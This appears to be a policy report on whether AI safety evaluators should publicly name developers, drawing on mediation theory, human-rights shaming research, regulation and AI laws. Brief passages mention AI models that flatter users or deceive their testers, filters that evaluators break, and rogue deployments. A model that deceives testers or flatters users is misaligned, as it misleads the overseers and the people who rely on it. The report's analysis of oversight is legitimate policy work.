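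| What the mediator has learned | Risk of war if it says "they will fight" | Risk of war if it says "they won't fight" |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger is probably willing to fight | 5 per cent | 30 per cent |
| The challenger is probably unwilling to fight | 3 per cent | 20 per cent |

A mediator who cares only about peace will always say that the challenger will fight, whatever the mediator has learned, because war is less likely if the holder believes this. The holder can work this out, so it learns nothing from the warning, even when it is true, and keeps 45 per cent as before.

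The holder would believe a mediator who partly shared its interests, because that mediator would also want the holder to keep more land when it was safe. If war would harm the mediator as much as it would harm the holder, the mediator tells the truth only if it values the holder's share roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as the holder does. A less biased mediator would exaggerate the danger, and a more biased one would encourage reckless risks.

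Kydd's main examples are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the islands, but Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, told the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milošević gave way. Russia was sympathetic to Serbia, so it had no reason to exaggerate NATO's determination.

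These cases fit the argument but don't prove it. Haig admitted that his sympathies were with Britain, so Galtieri ignored a mediator biased against him rather than a neutral one. Milošević had been under NATO bombing for three months and might have given way whoever delivered the message.

Honest mediation also doesn't always reduce the risk of war in the model. In the example above, an honest mediator would produce a 20 per cent risk half the time and a 5 per cent risk the other half. The average is 12.5 per cent, the same as with no mediator. Honest advice reduces the risk when the holder would otherwise concede almost nothing, but it can increase the risk when the holder was about to make a generous offer and learns that it doesn't need to.

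Kydd allows for two exceptions. First, a mediator may be truthful if it wants to be hired again and people can later check what it said. Kydd's 2006 paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found that wanting to keep a reputation for honesty could offset limited bias or indifference. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, adds that mediators from democracies have more to lose from deceiving people, because a free press is more likely to find out. Second, when both sides are unsure about the same facts, such as the likely effects of an agreement, a neutral expert may have no reason to mislead either of them.

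AI evaluators mostly report facts of that kind. A developer that doubts a report of broken filters can repeat the attack and see whether it works. Kydd's problem returns when the evaluator tells the developer something it can't check, such as "the government will step in unless you delay the release". If the evaluator would want a delay whether or not the warning were true, the developer should discount it.

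The same applies to an evaluator's public statements. People have little reason to believe reassurance from an evaluator that mainly wants to keep its access, or alarm from one that wants every release delayed. An evaluator is more believable when it publishes results that don't suit it. For example, METR's finding that companies could probably have shut down a large rogue deployment makes its warnings about small ones easier to trust.

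Kydd also explains why a party might accept a mediator biased against it. If people think that only weak parties refuse mediation, even a weak party is better off accepting, because refusing would reveal its weakness. A developer would be in the same position if customers and governments assumed that a company that refused a strict evaluator had something to hide.

### Quick settlements and secret talks

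Research on real peace agreements supports part of Kydd's case for biased mediators, though for a different reason. In *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009), Isak Svensson compared neutral and biased mediators in civil wars and found that biased mediation was more likely to produce agreements with detailed arrangements such as power-sharing. He argued that a neutral mediator mainly wants the war to end and may hurry the parties into an agreement with little detail, whereas a biased one takes care to protect its own side. Detailed arrangements may help peace last, but including them in an agreement doesn't show that anyone carried them out.

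A neutral AI evaluator can be in a similar hurry. If it wants above all to finish an assessment on good terms before the release date, it may accept a vague promise to "strengthen safeguards". To avoid this, it needs to care about the people at risk from the product as firmly as a biased mediator cares about its ally, but it doesn't need to favour one company.

In *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), Kyle Beardsley found that mediation made international crises more likely to end in an agreement, but that the benefit faded and could reverse over time, especially when mediators had used strong leverage. A deal that is attractive under outside pressure may no longer suit the parties once the mediator turns to other matters. Similarly, a developer that repairs its filters because an evaluator is about to publish may weaken them again after a few months if customers complain about refusals. The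 evaluator should therefore test a repair when the developer announces it and again after the pressure has gone.

Anthony Wanis-St. John studied secret channels in *Back-Channel Negotiation* (2006) and in later work on talks between Israel and the Palestinians. Secrecy lets leaders explore concessions without first admitting that they are talking to an enemy, and it keeps opponents from wrecking the talks early. Israelis and Palestinians reached the Oslo agreement of 1993 through a secret channel while their official delegations were making no progress in Washington. But the people left out of the talks had less reason to support the agreement, and leaders who get used to a secret channel may never build that support.

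Sri Lanka provides evidence for both sides of this argument. The ceasefire talks left out Muslims, who lived in the affected areas, and largely bypassed the president, who later helped undermine the process. Yet Sørbø and colleagues think the ceasefire might not have happened if Norway had insisted on including everyone. A scheme to share aid after the 2004 tsunami ran into delays while its supporters sought wider backing.

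Private talks about AI safeguards also leave people out. When CAISI and OpenAI dealt privately with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, its users had no say, but both they and the negotiators wanted a quick repair. The users' interests would have differed from the negotiators' if CAISI and OpenAI had privately agreed that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Judging one party and reconciling two

Mediators' records make private work look worse than it is in some ways and better in others. Successful secret talks may remain secret, and a government that changed its mind in private does not want to publicise it. Mediators also tend to get the hardest disputes. Suppose a mediator raises the chance of settlement from 80 to 90 per cent in easy disputes and from 20 to 30 per cent in hard ones. If there are 50 of each, and mediators take on 10 easy disputes and 40 hard ones, they settle 21 of their 50,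 or 42 per cent. The parties in the other 50, most of them easy, settle 34 by themselves, or 68 per cent, so mediation looks harmful even though it helped in both kinds of dispute.

Comparing the results of public and private methods is likely to make publicity by AI evaluators look less effective than it is. Evaluators report problems privately first, so the ones that are easy to fix never reach the public. They name a developer mainly when private engagement has failed, which is when the developer is least willing to act. If fewer repairs follow public warnings than private ones, the reason may only be that evaluators saved public warnings for the hardest cases.

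An evaluator also does a different job from a mediator. A mediator succeeds when both sides accept the terms, but a finding about an AI model can be correct even if the developer rejects it. The evaluator therefore needs the developer's consent to get access to the model, but not to reach a conclusion. A mediator who publicly blames one side also gives the other an advantage in the negotiation, whereas an evaluator that has found broken filters isn't negotiating an agreement between two parties.

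The people most at risk, the AI company's customers, are also absent when an evaluator and a developer agree to say nothing, so they can't object to the terms. In peace talks, each side can at least speak for itself, though civilians often can't. The UN's advice to keep public criticism to a minimum is therefore sound for an evaluator acting as a go-between, for instance in a dispute between a developer and a government over a release date. The evaluator could reasonably decline to say which of them was being difficult, but it should still publish its test results.

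## Measured effects of public naming

Most research on the effects of public naming studies governments that abuse human rights, and its results conflict. Some governments improve their election laws after outsiders criticise them, while others go on killing and torturing people. The strongest evidence is about companies and shows that publicity about one firm can make neighbouring firms more careful. There is little evidence on AI developers, and studies rarely compare naming with private pressure, the comparison an evaluator needs.

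### Better political rights, continued violence

The first global statistical study of public naming was *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008). It covered 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and three sources of publicity about human rights abuses: press releases and reports by Amnesty International, articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. Hafner-Burton compared the publicity a country received in one year with its conduct in the next, allowing for its earlier conduct, wealth, population, wars and system of government. She looked separately at political rights, such as fair elections, and at political terror, which includes murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment.

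Terror did not generally fall after publicity, and some kinds rose. For each additional source that criticised a country, its torture score was 0.047 points higher the following year, on a scale from 0 to 2. Even a country criticised by all three sources would score only about 0.14 points higher than one criticised by none. Political rights tended to improve, but in the main analysis the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It was clearer in some later tests, including one of conduct three years after the publicity.

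Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. A government may be able to pass an election law but unable to control its police, prison guards or local militias. Or it may make an easy improvement to relieve outside pressure and then use violence to cancel it out. She finds both in Nigeria. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in 1993, held local elections while terrorising citizens to keep them from the polls. Olusegun Obasanjo, who later won the presidency, opened investigations into past abuses and began to restructure the police, but he couldn't stop ethnic and local fighting that killed almost 1,000 people within a few months.

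An AI developer can also choose the easiest response. OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators, for example, gave the evaluators much less access than Sam Altman had promised. An evaluator that names a developer should therefore say exactly what it wants changed and then test for that change. Otherwise the developer may respond to a report of broken filters by appointing an advisory board without fixing the filters.

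Hafner-Burton found that publicity worked no better on governments that had made public promises, even though critics could point to the broken promise. After publicity, countries that had ratified the UN convention against torture were more likely than others to kill more of their citizens, and democracies responded no better than other governments. This is discouraging for campaigns based on voluntary commitments, such as the complaint that Google had broken its Seoul promises. The finding may not apply to companies, though, because customers can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country.

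The study's main weakness is that it can't establish cause. Critics of a government may have been publicizing a crackdown that was already growing, and Hafner-Burton acknowledges that terror might have been even worse without the publicity.

*Shame on You* (Franklin, 2008) examined how seven Latin American governments responded to 873 challenges from their opponents between 1981 and 1995, and found that human rights criticism led them to use less repression against later challenges. But Hafner-Burton's regional test for the Americas found more terror in the year after publicity. Both results could be right if criticism restrains soldiers at the next demonstration but does nothing for people already in prison. Franklin's seven countries are too few to show what would happen elsewhere.

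### Mass killing

Naming seems to have done some good in the most extreme cases. In *J'Accuse!*, Krain (2012) studied genocides and politicides (campaigns to kill people for their politics) that were under way between 1976 and 2008. Using ordered logit, a statistical method for outcomes with ranked levels, he found that the killing became less severe after publicity, whether it came from Amnesty, the media of richer countries or the UN commission. Since the killing had already begun in every case, the study can't show whether naming prevents such killing from starting. The effect may also be small, even though it is statistically significant.

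Another study, described in Peace Science Digest, found that naming helped only in politicides, where one Amnesty report raised the chance that the killing would become less severe from 63 to 66.5 per cent. At those rates, 126 of 200 politicides would ease without a report and 133 with one, so Amnesty's reports would have caused only 7 of the 133 improvements. The researchers could not test their explanation of why naming worked in one kind of killing and not the other.

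The timing of a statement matters too. A 2015 extract from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy quotes researchers who examined the Red Cross's public statements during the Bosnian civil war. The Red Cross voiced concern 13 times, 11 of them quite mildly, and tended to do so only after a massacre. Killing did not fall in the following weeks. The statements came too late to save those victims and were too mild to frighten many commanders, so they are a poor test of what an early, forceful warning could do. An AI evaluator that spoke only after a dangerous model had caused harm would probably have an equally poor record.

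### Who criticises, and who joins in

Criticism is more effective when other people act on it. Murdie and Davis (2012) used Reuters news stories to collect instances of public criticism by more than 400 international human rights organisations, such as Human Rights Watch demanding action from the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. They compared these events with the treatment of people in about 130 states between 1992 and 2004.

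*Shaming and blaming*, the researchers' own summary on OpenGlobalRights, reports that criticism by these organisations brought no improvement by itself. It worked when many human rights groups were also active inside the country, or when other governments, international bodies or prominent outsiders joined in. It worked best with both, and the outside pressure mattered more. The summary doesn't give the size of the improvements. Outsiders may also prefer to join campaigns that already look likely to succeed, which would make their help seem more effective than it is.

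Critics can encourage others to apply pressure by giving them information. *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* (Murdie and Peksen, 2013) found that the work of human rights organisations made sanctions against repressive governments more likely, and that the information they produced seemed to matter more than any strength they gave to local groups. A bank choosing between two models or a senator drafting a law can use an AI evaluator's findings, even though the evaluator itself can't fine a developer.

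Murdie and Davis also conclude that an organisation can influence a country it can't enter. That is only partly reassuring for an evaluator that loses access, because refugees can describe what is happening in a closed country, but very few people outside an AI company can describe an unreleased model.

Who makes the criticism also affects how the target responds. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2018) analysed 41,066 recommendations from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on one another's human rights records and the government under review states publicly which recommendations it accepts. The study compared similar recommendations from different countries, allowing for the subject and how much each demanded.

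Governments were more likely to accept recommendations from governments that voted similarly to them at the UN. An increase of one standard deviation in voting similarity, which is a moderately large difference, raised the chance of acceptance by 6 percentage points, and by 8 points for the most demanding recommendations. Criticism from a friendly government is harder to dismiss as hostility, because that government has something to lose by criticising and so probably means it. Having something to lose also leads friendly governments to criticise each other less harshly. At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it.

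Acceptance is a weak measure of influence because a government can accept a recommendation and then ignore it. Terman and Voeten cite a UPR Info finding that, after about two and a half years, governments had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 per cent of those they had not. Even if acceptance caused the whole gap, eight more acceptances per 100 recommendations would lead governments to at least partly carry out only about two more (8 × 0.29 ≈ 2.3). The true number is probably lower, because governments readily accept recommendations they already intended to follow.

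AISI and METR depend on developers' cooperation and want to keep it, so a developer can less easily dismiss their criticism as malice. DeepSeek can more easily dismiss criticism from CAISI, which belongs to the government of a rival power.

Public criticism can also backfire. Terman later studied how people react when foreigners criticise their country, and told UChicago News that such criticism increased both nationalist feeling and hostility to human rights advocacy. Leaders then gain support by resisting and lose it by giving in. After Western countries condemned Uganda and Nigeria in 2014 for trying to criminalise homosexuality, some observers reported a rise in abuses against gay and transgender people.

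An AI company has no voters to rally, but its government may defend it. If AISI accused an American developer of misleading the public, the developer could present the accusation as a foreign attack on American industry. That risk would be smaller if an American evaluator published the same finding.

### What the comparisons leave out

Nearly all of these studies lack data on private pressure. They count a country as under no pressure if no one criticised it publicly, although Red Cross delegates or friendly ambassadors may have been pressing its government for years.

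Suppose governments stop a certain abuse in 10 per cent of cases when nobody intervenes, in 30 per cent when someone presses them privately, and in 40 per cent when someone also names them publicly. Naming then adds 10 percentage points to the effect of private pressure. A researcher who can't see the private pressure compares the 40 per cent with the average for all the governments that weren't named. If half of those were under private pressure, the average is 20 per cent, and naming seems to add 20 points, twice the figure relevant to an evaluator that always reports privately first. These studies therefore don't measure q − p, the extra chance of a repair in the earlier formula for deciding whether to publish.

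The choice of whom to name also biases the results in both directions. Critics who try private talks first are left with the hardest cases, as mediators are, so naming looks less effective than it is. But critics also tend to speak when abuses are at their worst, and extreme violence often subsides by itself, so a decline that would have happened anyway can look like an effect of naming.

Critics do not always name the worst offenders. In 2000, 11 countries had the worst possible score for terror in Hafner-Burton's data, but only three of them were among Amnesty's ten main targets, which also included the United States and the United Kingdom. Critics may choose a prominent country because more people will pay attention.

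Researchers try to correct for this with instrumental variables, which should affect how much publicity a country gets but have no other connection with how it treats people. For terror, Hafner-Burton used the size of a country's armed forces and how often it missed votes at the UN. Both predicted publicity only weakly, and the size of the armed forces is a doubtful choice because a government can also use a large army to repress people. She advises particular caution with the result.

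*Human Rights "Naming & Shaming" and Civil War Violence* (2012) found that UN criticism seemed to reduce violence in civil wars, but the size, reliability and even direction of the results changed with the statistical method. The paper calls for data on shorter periods and more specific targets. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming*, a review of research on mass atrocities, also found mixed results and little evidence on what makes naming effective. Applying an average effect from this research to AI companies would therefore be a mistake.

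AI evaluators could collect better data than human rights researchers have. They know when they told a developer about a fault, when the developer repaired it, and whether they had published the fault by then. On a small scale, METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests recorded both the recommendations and OpenAI's response. If several evaluators kept such records in the same form and pooled them, they could compare private reports with public ones for faults of similar severity.

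### One press release and 210 inspections

The best evidence on companies comes from a rule that left officials little choice over whom to name. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in the United States, began issuing press releases about serious violations. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), OSHA had to issue one whenever a violation led to a fine of at least $40,000, and it sent them to local media and trade publications.

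Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied how press releases about workplace safety fines affected other workplaces. Only fines above a cutoff led to a press release, so a factory fined $41,000 would get one and a factory fined $39,000 would not, though the two were probably much alike. If firms near a factory just above the cutoff became safer than firms near one just below it, the press release was probably the reason. The study used data on about 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*.

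After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one facility, other facilities broke far fewer rules and had fewer injuries. JLC's *Study: OSHA Violation Press Releases Increase Compliance* puts the improvement in compliance at 73 per cent. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The evidence suggested that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers.

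The comparison with inspections depends on how many firms are close enough to notice a press release, because small improvements at many workplaces add up to a large one. Johnson told Safety+Health that the comparison involved some assumptions, and that about 311 inspections of other facilities in the same industry and within 31 miles follow a press release. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a report about one developer could not lead to improvements at nearly as many firms.

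These results show that publicity deters other firms, but not that it reforms the firm named in the press release. Johnson's 2017 draft calls the effect on other firms general deterrence and the effect on the named firm specific deterrence. The two can differ because a neighbouring factory can still avoid bad publicity by fixing its machines, while the named factory has already suffered it. The named factory has also just been inspected and given a large fine, which might persuade it to improve even without publicity.

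General deterrence gives an AI evaluator another reason to publish. In the earlier example, publishing did good worth 30 but risked future access worth 42, so silence was better. Suppose publishing also made each of two rival developers 10 percentage points more likely to repair an equally serious fault that would otherwise do harm worth 100. That adds 20 to the value of publishing, raising it to 50, which is more than the 42 at risk. An evaluator that considers only the named developer's reaction may therefore stay silent too often.

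The study doesn't measure whether publishing violations makes it harder to get access to companies. OSHA has legal powers of inspection, so an employer can't simply shut it out over a press release. The effect may also have been specific to its time. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make such press releases less effective, although Johnson pointed out that workers at companies such as Google now publicise bad practices on social media. AI companies compete hard for skilled staff, who could put pressure on their employers as factory workers seem to have done in his study.

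### Face analysis and later AI systems

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), an early study of AI companies, compared firms that an audit had named with firms it had left out. The audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, identified a person's gender from a photograph. The products made very few mistakes with lighter-skinned men and many with darker-skinned women. Some months later, *Actionable Auditing* retested the three products on the same photographs, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had left out.

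| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 per cent | 17.0 per cent |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5 per cent | 4.1 per cent |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 per cent |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 per cent |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. The improvement was large, and all three companies are unlikely to have made it so quickly by chance. But they had received their results privately before publication, so the study can't separate the effect of the private notice from that of the publicity. Perhaps engineers learned what to fix from the private report, and managers let them fix it because publication was approaching.

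The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because the first audit did not include their products, which may also have been improving from an even worse start. The named companies also knew which set of photographs the auditors had used and could have tuned their products to it.

The face-analysis products of Amazon and Kairos still made many errors months after the audit publicly named their rivals, which suggests that the audit deterred the two companies little, if at all. Firms near a factory named in an OSHA press release knew that the same inspectors could visit them next. Amazon had less reason to expect a follow-up audit in 2018, because no permanent body tested every company's products of this kind. Naming one AI developer is more likely to deter others if they know that the evaluator will test them too.

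More recent AI cases are single episodes with nothing to compare them with. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of users complaining that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to hold back a release. Public criticism very likely hastened the withdrawal, but conditions were unusually favourable because OpenAI could easily restore the previous version and anyone with an account could see the fault.

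AISI's repeated tests of named models may eventually provide better evidence, but they don't yet show that publicity leads to safer behaviour. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, but OpenAI had presumably finished most of Astra's training before AISI's August report named Sol. A fair test would include models that OpenAI trained after the criticism and give every model the same tasks.

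### When naming is likely to work

Naming is most likely to lead to a repair when the repair is cheap and the target knows how to make it. The face-analysis companies could retrain a product on more varied photographs, whereas Obasanjo could not simply order an end to ethnic fighting. A developer can usually strengthen a filter within weeks, but it may not know how to stop a model from deceiving its testers, and delaying a release can be very expensive. For these harder problems, publication may do more good by warning other people than by pressuring the developer.

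For public naming to work, someone also has to be able to punish the target. In the OSHA study that was probably the workers, and in Murdie and Davis's it was other governments and international bodies. Few chatbot users will read an evaluator's report, and fewer will change products because of it. Large business customers, insurers, government buyers and the developer's own engineers are better audiences, so an evaluator should write its report to inform their decisions. A hospital, for instance, needs to know whether a reported fault affects the version it has bought.

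For public naming to work, its audience must believe the evaluator over the developer's denial. They have more reason to believe the evaluator when others can repeat the test, or when the evaluator clearly had something to lose by publishing. Naming should therefore be more effective when the evaluator reports a broken filter, which others can test, than when it reports that a manager ignored a warning about the filter. To support the claim about the manager, the evaluator may need a legislature or regulator that can demand the records.

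Naming one developer deters others only if they expect the same treatment. An evaluator could announce in advance how serious a finding must be before it names the company responsible, and apply that threshold to everyone, much as OSHA did with its $40,000 threshold for fines. This would also make it harder for a developer to claim that the evaluator had singled it out. If enough findings fell just above and just below the threshold, researchers could use Johnson's method to measure the effect of naming, though with so few developers that could take many years.

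## Access and disclosure required by law

A developer that dislikes what METR or AISI publishes can decline to let them test its next model, but it can't refuse an evaluator with a legal right to examine the model. In the earlier calculation, publishing did good worth 30, and silence was better only because publishing put future access at risk. If the law guarantees that access whatever the evaluator publishes, the evaluator should publish.

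Laws rarely guarantee everything an evaluator wants. Suppose access is worth 120, with 84 coming from documents and tests the developer must provide and 36 from what its staff volunteer. Publication then risks only 0.35 × 36 = 12.6, so the evaluator should still publish. Staying silent would be better only if the volunteered part were worth more than about 86.

A legal right also applies to developers that would refuse a voluntary test, but they can still resist by going to court, taking months to answer a request, or supplying only what the evaluator asked for. Kalkar and colleagues cite a case in Michigan, where the state's auditor general asked the unemployment agency for data on an automated system. The agency relied on an outside software company to retrieve the data and failed to supply it completely, credibly or on time, which delayed the audits. A company can also keep a product out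 of the places where the law applies, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation.

A right of entry also does not ensure that an evaluator will notice a missing record. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels, the highest of which requires being able to rule out serious deception by the company. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

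### What the laws require

| Law | Who must admit whom | Who receives the findings | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026) | Companies must give the European Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints, information and access to their models | The AI Office | What the Commission decides to publish, within a confidentiality rule |
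| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor | The developer, then a state agency and the attorney general | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Nobody in particular | No findings that the laws require |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | The largest developers must admit a licensed evaluator | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time | A summary and a redacted report |

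### The European Union

The AI Office can demand documents and other information from a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. If the answers aren't enough, or if it suspects a risk to the EU as a whole, it can test the model itself and ask for the source code. The Commission can then require the company to obey the AI Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or supplying misleading information. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

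These powers would help most with findings about a company's conduct. In the example of the broken filters, the AI Office could demand the developer's test results from before the announcement and find out whether the developer knew it was false. An evaluator working by permission might never see those results. But the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

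Article 78 of the Act requires officials, and outside experts working for them, to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of investigations. It also preserves the authorities' right to issue warnings. The Commission could therefore probably warn hospitals that a model's filters fail, without explaining how to defeat them. It does not have to warn them, because the Act does not require it to publish its evaluations. An expert appointed by the AI Office may be less free to speak than Apollo, whose contract with OpenAI lets it explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

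If a company offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can also make the offer legally binding and close the case. A binding commitment is much stronger than a private promise to a voluntary institute, because the company can't quietly abandon it later.

### Illinois and California

California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois went further in July 2026 by also requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

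The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its obligations, not whether its models are safe. An audit could reveal that the developer skipped a test it had committed to in its framework. But if the framework set no standard for filters, the audit might not cover filters that a tester can break in two days. Developers may therefore prefer to write vague frameworks, which are easier to comply with.

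The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to give the report to the state agency and the attorney general (Cooley, 2026). The officials should therefore be able to see what the developer redacted. Journalists may not be able to get the redacted material from them, because the law exempts some of this information from freedom-of-information requests (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

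Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so bad publicity may worry it more than the fine.

Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* explains that the law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and that the state will also set up a way for the public to report them. An evaluator could presumably use this public channel, subject to any confidentiality it had promised.

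California's two laws of September 2026 regulate evaluators rather than developers. SB 813 lets an evaluator earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues point out that SB 813 doesn't require any developer to be evaluated. The designation could still help a strict evaluator compete with a lenient one if large customers insisted on a designated evaluator.

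Connecticut instead gives companies an incentive to invite evaluators in. In its pilot scheme, a company that passes an approved evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. However, this also encourages companies to choose evaluators that are likely to pass them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours, which protect outside evaluators from legal action over good-faith testing. An evaluator that had lost its private access could then at least examine the public product without fearing a lawsuit.

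### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give evaluators much stronger rights than any state has given them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and Congress had not passed it by the end of November.

Its strictest rules would cover developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an evaluator with a licence from the Commerce Department and give it the unredacted records, systems and staff it reasonably needed. The evaluator would report at least every six months, on this timetable:

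1. The evaluator sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department simultaneously.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the evaluator what it has done or will do about the problems.
3. Within another seven days, the evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, with a justification for what it has removed.

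The developer could not first negotiate with the evaluator over whether to tell the government. It could make redactions, but officials could ask the Commerce Department to review any that seemed too broad. If the evaluator concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

Even then, the public might not hear immediately, because the secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, which could last up to 45 days. The bill also does not give the evaluator a separate right to publish its own report. The bill's ban on knowingly false statements covers only the formal report that accompanies a new model, so it might not cover the announcement about the filters.

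The licensing rules would partly counter the pressure to be lenient. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair. A lenient evaluator would therefore risk its whole business. But the developer would still choose its evaluator, and an evaluator might expect nobody to discover its mistake before the contract came up for renewal.

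All of this would need competent officials. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points to a weakness in the bill, which establishes the under secretary in charge of the scheme in a short definition. The government's existing testing centre, CAISI, has already struggled with a small budget and rapid changes of leadership.

The original bill would have barred states from imposing new audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers, which could have threatened Illinois's audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws stand. The revised text had not appeared ten days later.

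Congress also has rival plans to consider. Representative Ted Lieu wants to let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns and is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers better against mistaken or political orders, but it slows the response to a real emergency.

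Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take. A Republican president can also veto any AI bill.

### Secret examinations and public orders

American bank supervisors have combined legal access with secrecy for decades. Examiners can inspect a bank's records and question its staff without the bank's consent. They keep their findings and rating confidential, and the bank may not disclose its rating either, even a good one. If the supervisor takes formal action, however, the law generally requires it to publish the final order, so the public learns the bank's name and what it has to change.

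Secrecy has a special justification in banking. News that examiners are worried can cause depositors to withdraw their money, which can destroy a bank that might have recovered. AI developers have no real equivalent, because customers who leave a chatbot over its broken filters may hurt the company but don't make the filters worse.

The ban on advertising a good rating would suit AI better. It would have stopped Google from citing AISI's tests without describing the results in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The FRONTIER Act takes a more open approach than banking. It would exempt the full assessments from freedom-of-information requests but require a redacted version of each.

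### Naming a firm under investigation

In February 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed to announce investigations whenever this was in the public interest, usually naming the firm before reaching any finding. At the time, it normally announced an investigation into a regulated firm only in exceptional circumstances.

The FCA argued that early publicity would deter other firms, encourage witnesses and whistleblowers to come forward, and show the public that it was acting. Firms replied that about two-thirds of FCA investigations ended without action. A company might lose customers and see its share price fall over a suspicion that came to nothing, and a statement years later that the case had closed would not undo the damage. The chancellor and a House of Lords committee also criticised the plan.

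In November 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) offered firms ten days' notice, instead of one, before announcing that they were under investigation, and promised to consider the harm to them. This did not satisfy the critics, and in March 2025 the FCA dropped its proposed public-interest test for naming firms. It kept some narrower changes, such as confirming investigations that others had already made public.

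The firms had the better argument about most cases, because an open investigation shows only that a regulator has questions. The same caution should apply to an AI evaluator that suspects a developer of lying but has not seen the records. It applies much less to an evaluator that has already broken the filters and can repeat the attack.

The FCA also backed down, although no firm could have denied it access. A legal right of entry protects a regulator from losing access, but companies can still lobby ministers and legislators, who control its powers and can put pressure on its leaders.

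### Candour and consequences

AISI has no power to punish anyone, which may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic shared unpublished details of their safeguards with it. A company that could be fined 3 per cent of its turnover will want its lawyers to check every answer. Its engineers may stop writing down their doubts if an official can later demand to see them. In Illinois, the attorney general will receive the auditor's report, so an employee who admits a mistake to the auditor may be giving evidence to the attorney general.

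This objection is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the remarks that engineers decided not to make. Voluntary access has not made companies especially open. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, even though Apollo can't fine it. Bank examiners have legal powers and still have frank conversations with bankers, partly because the examiners keep those conversations secret.

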